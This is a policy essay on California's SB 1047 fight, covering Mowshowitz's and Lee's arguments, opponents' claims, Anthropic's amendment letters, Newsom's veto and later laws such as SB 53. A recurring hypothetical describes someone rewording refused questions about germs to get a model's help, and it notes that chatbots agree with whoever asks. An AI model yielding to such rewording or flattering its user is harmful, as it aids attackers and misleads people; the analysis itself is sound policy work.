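Mowshowitz was too generous to the bill on whether it mattered that the attacker could have managed without the model. Lee had compared Meta to the maker of a truck that someone fills with fertilizer and blows up. Mowshowitz answered that the bill would hold the truck maker responsible only if the bomb would not have worked in a different truck. An earlier draft came close to this, counting a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The June amendments replaced that test with a narrower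 exemption for *information* that is publicly accessible elsewhere. The exemption protects Meta if Llama explains an attack that any textbook explains, but it doesn't obviously apply if Llama carries out the attack itself, even if another program could have done the same. The committee made the change deliberately, because it worried that under the old test the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could escape the bill by pointing out that anyone can pick up a knife.

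Mowshowitz knew that the old wording had protected developers better, and he regretted the change. He relied instead on the courts, which he thought routinely ask whether a defendant created a new risk or only supplied something available anyway. His prediction about how judges would rule is reasonable, but Lee's argument was about the bill's text.

Even a critical harm would not have made Meta automatically liable. The Attorney General would have to choose to sue and then show that Meta had broken one of its duties, most likely the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A court would look at what Meta knew when it published the weights. If serious tests had found that the model gave attackers little they didn't already have, Meta would have a good defence, even though the tests turned out to be wrong. If the tests had found a large effect and Meta had published anyway,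 with safeguards it knew anyone could remove, it would probably lose.

Mowshowitz argued that Meta would probably lose such a case even without SB 1047, because everyone already owes others reasonable care under the common law, the law built up through judges' decisions. He thought "reasonable assurance" was somewhat stricter, but that a company unable to give it in good faith would usually also have failed to take reasonable care. He reminded readers that he was not a lawyer, and his comparison leaves out two differences. Negligence suits normally come after an injury, whereas SB 1047 let the state act beforehand. Ordinary negligence law can also relieve a manufacturer of liability when a stranger's crime causes the damage, but the bill expressly covered harms that a model had only "enabled".

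Lee and Mowshowitz disagreed less about the bill's effects than about whether those effects were good. Mowshowitz thought that at most one company, Meta, was seriously considering a $100 million open model. He accepted that Meta might sometimes be unable to give reasonable assurance for open weights when a rival could give it for a closed model. In such cases, he wanted Meta to keep the weights private whether or not the law required it. Lee considered this restriction a drawback of the bill. How often such cases would have arisen depends on how dangerous the next models turned out to be.

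### What the opponents claimed

Two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors led the opposition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published "The Little Tech Agenda" in July 2024, using "little tech" to mean start-ups. The firm's founders argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, that large companies use regulation to keep small ones out, and that the firm would back or oppose politicians of either party on this issue alone. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, had sent legislators a letter against the bill in June, signed by more than a hundred start-ups.

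The Y Combinator letter argued that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how someone would misuse their software, because the certificates carried a penalty for perjury. Wiener called this false in an open letter replying to a16z and Y Combinator at the start of July. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so it doesn't cover an honest mistake about a model's dangers.

Wiener was right about the claim as the investors put it, but the officer who signed still faced some risk. California's penal code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true like one they know to be false, and perjury carries up to four years in prison. A careful officer would therefore describe the tests and their limits rather than simply vouch that the model was safe. The risk was small and easy to avoid, but it was enough to make the clause useful to the bill's opponents.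 Wiener removed the criminal penalty in August.

Wiener also replied that start-ups would not be covered. This was true of nearly all of them. A company that spent less than $100 million training its own model would have had no obligations under the bill, nor would one that built a product on someone else's model, unless it spent tens of millions of dollars on fine-tuning. The committee assured critics that only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, but that floor applied to the original training run. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold for covered models without limit, because the text set no minimum cost for it. A small company that fine-tuned a large open model might then have been regulated.

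A third claim was that the shutdown requirement amounted to a kill switch and would in effect ban open models. The California Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument. The claim had some basis in earlier drafts, whose exclusion for open models was hard to follow, but none in the July text, which exempted copies outside the developer's control from the requirement.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, argued that legislators should regulate applications and not the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he said, and nobody expects its maker to guarantee how it is used. He thought no developer could ensure that nobody would ever use its model to do $500 million of damage. The bill did not require that guarantee, but his broader point is reasonable for ordinary products, where the company that sells the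 blender can be held responsible for it. The point is weaker when a criminal builds the application, because the regulator can then deal only with the model's developer.

Critics also found "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk" too vague. Mowshowitz answered that courts apply standards of reasonableness every day. That is true, but they rely on generations of cases about cars and machinery, and in 2024 there were no cases about AI catastrophes. A developer's lawyers would have had to guess, and cautious lawyers advise against release. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, warned in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that the bill especially threatened open-source AI. Lee shared this worry, and it is the best objection, because the same legal standard is harder to meet for a product that nobody can recall.

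The Frontier Model Division worried even some of the bill's supporters. Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that such an office, even if modest at first, would try to extend its powers. Mowshowitz conceded in "AI #75" that the Division was the main credible source of future overregulation. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who ended up in favour of signing the bill, recalled in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that he had nearly withdrawn his support when revisions seemed to give the new board too much power. The power to reset the fine-tuning threshold suggests these fears were sensible.

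### The fight over motives

Mowshowitz did not think most of the opposition was honest. In "AI #73" he described a strategy of making loud, exaggerated attacks, especially on Twitter, against "a different bill with different consequences" to create the illusion that people disliked the real one. In "AI #75" he wrote that a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen and others like him sometimes said openly that they cared only about their own profits, and lobbied accordingly.

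The firm had money at stake. It had invested in Mistral, a French developer of open models, and many start-ups save money by building on models they can download free. It had also announced that it would judge politicians by a single issue. But it said that what is good for start-ups is good for America. People who invest in technology often sincerely believe this, and Mowshowitz offered no evidence that Andreessen didn't believe it.

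Opponents made the same kind of accusation against Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The center's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors, and Hendrycks held adviser's shares in Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and could gain customers from a law requiring tests and audits. Mowshowitz called the attack baseless, pointing out that Hendrycks could have earned millions by working on AI capabilities and had refused even adviser's shares in Elon Musk's company xAI. In late July, Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares without payment.

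Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, whatever his reasons, because he promoted the bill while owning part of a company that might profit from it. Critics were entitled to mention this, so "baseless" is too strong. They had much less reason to suggest that profit was the purpose. The bill originally made the accreditation of auditors optional, and the Assembly committee made outside audits compulsory in its June amendments. Giving up the shares cost Hendrycks money and removed the conflict. Andreessen Horowitz could hardly do anything comparable, since investing is its whole business.

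Supporters of SB 1047 could cite a July poll of Californians by the AI Policy Institute, which found 59% in favour of the bill and 20% against. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, and its question reflected this. It described a law requiring safety tests from companies that develop advanced AI, and making them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. It left out any costs or objections. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll whose question described a new state agency, orders from bureaucrats and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups. Only 28% were in favour, with 46% against. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, and they were responding to the descriptions they were given. The July poll is decent evidence that Californians liked the idea of compulsory safety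 tests, but not of what they would have thought of the bill after hearing both sides.

Mowshowitz's charge that opponents misdescribed the bill is much better supported. The claims about prison and kill switches misstated the July text, and the blog post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* recalls people on Twitter saying that the bill would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. It is harder to establish that opponents misdescribed the bill on purpose. Mowshowitz himself wrote that they either hallucinated or fabricated their version of it, and only fabrication would be deliberate.

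One episode suggests that opponents of the bill simply misunderstood it, because they attacked an exemption that would have spared many developers most of the work of complying. The drafts before June had a "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most of the requirements if it could show that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The exemption was optional. A developer that couldn't tell in advance whether its model qualified could follow the ordinary safety rules, train and test the model, and then claim the exemption. The Chamber of Commerce nevertheless complained of a catch-22, since developers could not test a model before training it and could not train it before deciding that it qualified. The committee quoted this complaint when it removed the exemption, and added that it made little sense to excuse some of the largest models altogether. Mowshowitz blamed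 lobbyists who either had not understood the exemption or were acting against their own interests for reasons he couldn't see.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the opposition more charitably in the interview *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*. He called the bill modest and said some opponents were reacting less to its contents than to the fear that it was the first step towards shutting down AI development. That fear was not absurd, since some of the bill's supporters, including Mowshowitz, did think AI could kill everyone.

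## Anthropic's "support if amended" letter and what became of the bill

Anthropic was a more awkward critic for the bill's supporters because it agreed with them about the danger. On 23 July, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, taking a "support if amended" position on SB 1047. It did not support the bill as it stood, but it thought AI systems would probably soon be able to help with large cyberattacks and biological weapons, or to act destructively on their own, and that companies had too little incentive to manage these risks without regulation.

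### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", under which each leading developer would have a plan for preventing catastrophes, tell the public honestly about it, and have a reason to make it work. SB 1047 already required such plans, called safety and security protocols. Anthropic's own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits it to stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had promised to publish similar plans.

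Anthropic mainly objected that the state could enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer whose protocol did not give reasonable assurance. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting their policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic warned that officials who had never built such a model might require the wrong precautions, and companies would have to follow them.

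Anthropic proposed that any company spending over $100 million to train a model should publish a protocol but decide for itself what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or carry out its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a company with a deficient protocol would share the liability, even if the catastrophe was an attack by someone else.

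To justify that last part, Anthropic contrasted AI with a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's maker, who could not have prevented the attack. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse, and Anthropic thought this gave developers a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This is a good answer to Andrew Ng's comparison with an electric motor, at least for closed models, but it works less well for open ones because anyone can train the refusals away.

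Anthropic asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, which the state would not need if it no longer judged protocols in advance. An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, could only raise the thresholds for covered models. Anthropic also wanted to limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements about a protocol or failures to follow it. It feared that the bill's broader wording would protect people who leaked trade secrets over unrelated grievances. It also wanted to delete two sections, one on uniform pricing for computing and AI models and one that made cloud companies identify their large customers. It said the second duplicated federal requirements, though the main federal rule on the subject was still a proposal.

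### Two readings of the liability proposal

Mowshowitz responded to the letter in "AI #75". Sources had told him that it was not Anthropic's actual proposal, or what it would take to win the company's support, so he analysed only the letter's text. He thought it described a different bill that would require Anthropic to do what it already did and might reduce its liability if something went wrong.

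The trouble came from two passages proposing rules that Mowshowitz thought would work very differently. In its outline, Anthropic wrote that a developer should share liability if its protocol "falls short of best practices or relevant standards" in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe. In its detailed list, it asked for a clause making the protocol's quality "a factor" in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

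Suppose a company's protocol is to ask each new model 200 questions about dangerous germs and release the model if it refuses nearly all of them. The company follows the protocol. A month later someone rewords the questions, gets the help he needs and kills a thousand people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families can argue that a careful developer would have tried rewording the questions too. Following the protocol does not excuse the company if it was careless in choosing that protocol.

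On the first reading, liability depends on the protocol. The company followed its protocol, so the families have to prove that the protocol fell short of some recognized standard and that this contributed to the attack. Anthropic had written in the same letter that the field had no established best practices, so the company's lawyers could reply that no such standard existed. Mowshowitz thought this rule would make lawsuits harder to win, reduce the damages, and partly protect any company that did what Anthropic was already doing.

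On the second reading, the jury still asks whether the company took reasonable care, and the weak protocol is one piece of evidence against it. A court would consider the protocol even without the statute, so the law hardly changes. Mowshowitz still saw some benefit, because lawyers, juries and the companies would pay more attention to protocols if a statute mentioned them.

Mowshowitz presumed that Anthropic meant the second, and the letter supports him. In it, Anthropic described its aim as strengthening and clarifying existing law, and never wrote that a bad protocol should be the *only* route to liability. Mowshowitz also asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, which agreed that the first version would weaken the law, but this is poor evidence because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. The first reading is best taken as a warning about how a careless drafter might have turned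 the letter into law.

### Enforcement before or after harm

His deeper objection, which applies to both readings, is that a company cannot pay more than it has and people who have been killed cannot sue. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It has no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent ten times that much expected damage. Mowshowitz wrote that the incentives "cap out exactly where we care most about reducing risk". A lawsuit might also take years, and many of these companies expected AI to become far more powerful before the case was resolved.

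Tougher liability rules would not solve this. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes whether or not it was careless. The families in the example would no longer have to argue about the protocol, but the company would have no more money to give them than before. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the limit of the policy.

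Anthropic argued for waiting, saying that early rules might lock the industry into poor practices and that developers knew more than regulators about what worked. It added that honest sceptics could accept a deterrent, since they could ignore risks they didn't believe in and pay if they were wrong. This argument is weakest for the disasters in question, because a sceptic who is wrong about them may be unable to pay.

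Mowshowitz overstated his case when he complained of a "total lack of pre-harm enforcement", since Anthropic had kept the state's power to act in the cases it listed. But the company with the 200 questions would have broken no rule until people died, unless the danger was visibly imminent. No state official would have been responsible for reading its protocol. An employee who warned that the model was obviously dangerous would have gained no new protection, because the company was following its plan. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Anthropic meant its own policy to be followed "technically rather than spiritually". This inference is weak, because a company can want narrow legal duties and still hold itself to stricter standards.

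Mowshowitz granted that Anthropic's proposed changes kept the transparency rules and removed an agency that might have expanded its own powers. He also thought a limited law could reduce the pressure for a worse one. He considered many of the detailed edits clear improvements, but thought they would have been more helpful if there had been fewer of them and they had come earlier.

To decide whether he could support such a bill, Mowshowitz imagined that it was 2025, SB 1047 had failed, the federal government was doing nothing new, and the letter's version was the only bill on offer. He split that bill into "SB 2025.1" and "SB 2025.2". SB 2025.1 would require every company training a $100 million model to notify the state and file a protocol, even one that amounted to "lol we're Meta". He thought this requirement was better than nothing. SB 2025.2 would deal with liability. On the first reading,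 he would probably oppose the whole package, even with no alternative. On the second reading, he would support a well-drafted version, though he didn't think it would be enough.

Mowshowitz wrote that the letter, taken alone, looked like an attempt to sound supportive while weakening or sabotaging the bill. But he advised readers to wait, and said that Anthropic's response to the final version would be a key test of the company.

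### The August amendments and Anthropic's second letter

The committee passed SB 1047 with major amendments on 15 August, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* (2024). The amendments required developers to take reasonable care instead of giving reasonable assurance. They also removed the Frontier Model Division and stopped the state from seeking damages for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Anyone who spent $10 million fine-tuning a covered model became responsible for the result. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) pointed out that only a new law could change the bill's cost thresholds, so officials could no longer extend the bill to small companies by lowering the fine-tuning threshold.

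In *AI #78* (2024), Mowshowitz checked the amendments against Anthropic's requests. The first six in the table are those that Anthropic treated as major.

| Anthropic's request | Result, by Mowshowitz's count |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Mostly met, but the state could still seek injunctions |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met |
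| Delete the section on uniform pricing | Met |
| Delete customer checks by cloud companies | Not met |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Mostly met |
| Demand less precision in testing plans | Met |
| Fix wording that might prevent outside testing | Met |
| Remove criminal penalties and mentions of perjury | Met |
| Exclude authorized military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" | Met |
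| Have developers publish a redacted protocol | Met |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly met |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly met, as the bill included both |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Not met |

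Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline because it matched the existing rule for cybersecurity incidents. The count leaves out one request, which was to delete the catch-all for other grave harms. That provision stayed in the bill.

Wiener said he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", as Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*. Samuel Hammond, who had thought the bill went too far, now called it "very reasonable", while Dean Ball acknowledged the improvements but stayed opposed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who wanted strong regulation, wrote that the changes broke his heart, though he still supported the bill. Mowshowitz thought the new version was more likely to pass and had a better ratio of benefits to costs, but would do less good overall than the old one.

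On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Anthropic put the new text about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for, while Mowshowitz had judged it closer to Anthropic's version. The letter also listed whistleblower protection among the issues that legislators had not addressed, although Mowshowitz had counted that request as mostly met. Anthropic had two larger remaining concerns: the Attorney General could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for the auditors whom every covered developer would have to hire.

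Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to support the bill publicly, and had said he would be disappointed if it stayed neutral. Anthropic's letter to the governor falls between support and neutrality. Its subject line gives only the bill's number, and critics later pointed out that such letters customarily state "support" or "oppose" there. Yet some of the bill's supporters, in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, counted Anthropic as having come out in favour, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. The letter narrowly meets Mowshowitz's standard. Anthropic had promised support only if legislators made every change, so it didn't have to tell the governor that the bill was probably worth having, but it did so without ever asking him to sign.

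### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it did not consider whether a system worked in risky settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, according to IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* (2024). He also objected that the bill focused on large models when small ones could pose similar risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2024).

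His second reason was stronger. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold, and that open model nearly matched GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks. The first reason suits a law about privacy or discrimination, because whether a system handles sensitive data has little to do with whether it can help someone build a weapon.

In *AI #73* Mowshowitz had wondered why legislators would not override a veto, given the bill's overwhelming margins, though he had heard it was unlikely. An override in California requires two thirds of all the members of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had received three votes more than that in the Senate but six fewer in the Assembly. The legislature had not overridden any governor in more than forty years, and it did not override this veto. Mowshowitz had given up the idea by August, when he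 wrote that "they never override a veto".

### The laws that followed

The situation he had imagined for 2025 came about almost exactly. SB 1047 had failed, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress had passed nothing comparable. Senator Wiener was promoting SB 53, a transparency bill that drew on a working group Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener's office described the new bill as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

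SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

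This is close to "SB 2025.1", with more enforcement than Mowshowitz had expected. A framework must cover certain subjects, so a blank one would break the law, and the state can fine a company that ignores its own promises. The developer with the 200 questions could still choose weak tests. If they failed, the families would rely on ordinary negligence law, because SB 53 contains neither version of "SB 2025.2". SB 53 does fix one fault he found in Anthropic's letter, by allowing employees responsible for safety to report a catastrophic danger even if their company has followed its framework.

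Anthropic got the 15 days it had asked for in 2024. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, as Anthropic had earlier requested, according to a California Assembly analysis of the late changes. They exempted misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Bad publicity will probably deter such companies more than the fine.

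In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, preferring its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Part of its case, KQED reported in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, was that it already did what the bill required. Mowshowitz had made the same point about the July letter, but as a criticism. SB 53 requires little new of Anthropic, but it also binds competitors, and it would bind Anthropic's managers if they later wanted to disclose less.

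New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but they must report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline Anthropic had tried to remove from SB 1047. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds a requirement for independent audits, which CSIS discusses in *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*. Large developers will need an audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, but SB 53 does not. The audits partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody would check the companies' plans. How much they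 help will depend on whether auditors judge the quality of a plan or only whether the company followed it. An auditor who only confirmed that a company had asked its 200 questions would not have prevented the attack.
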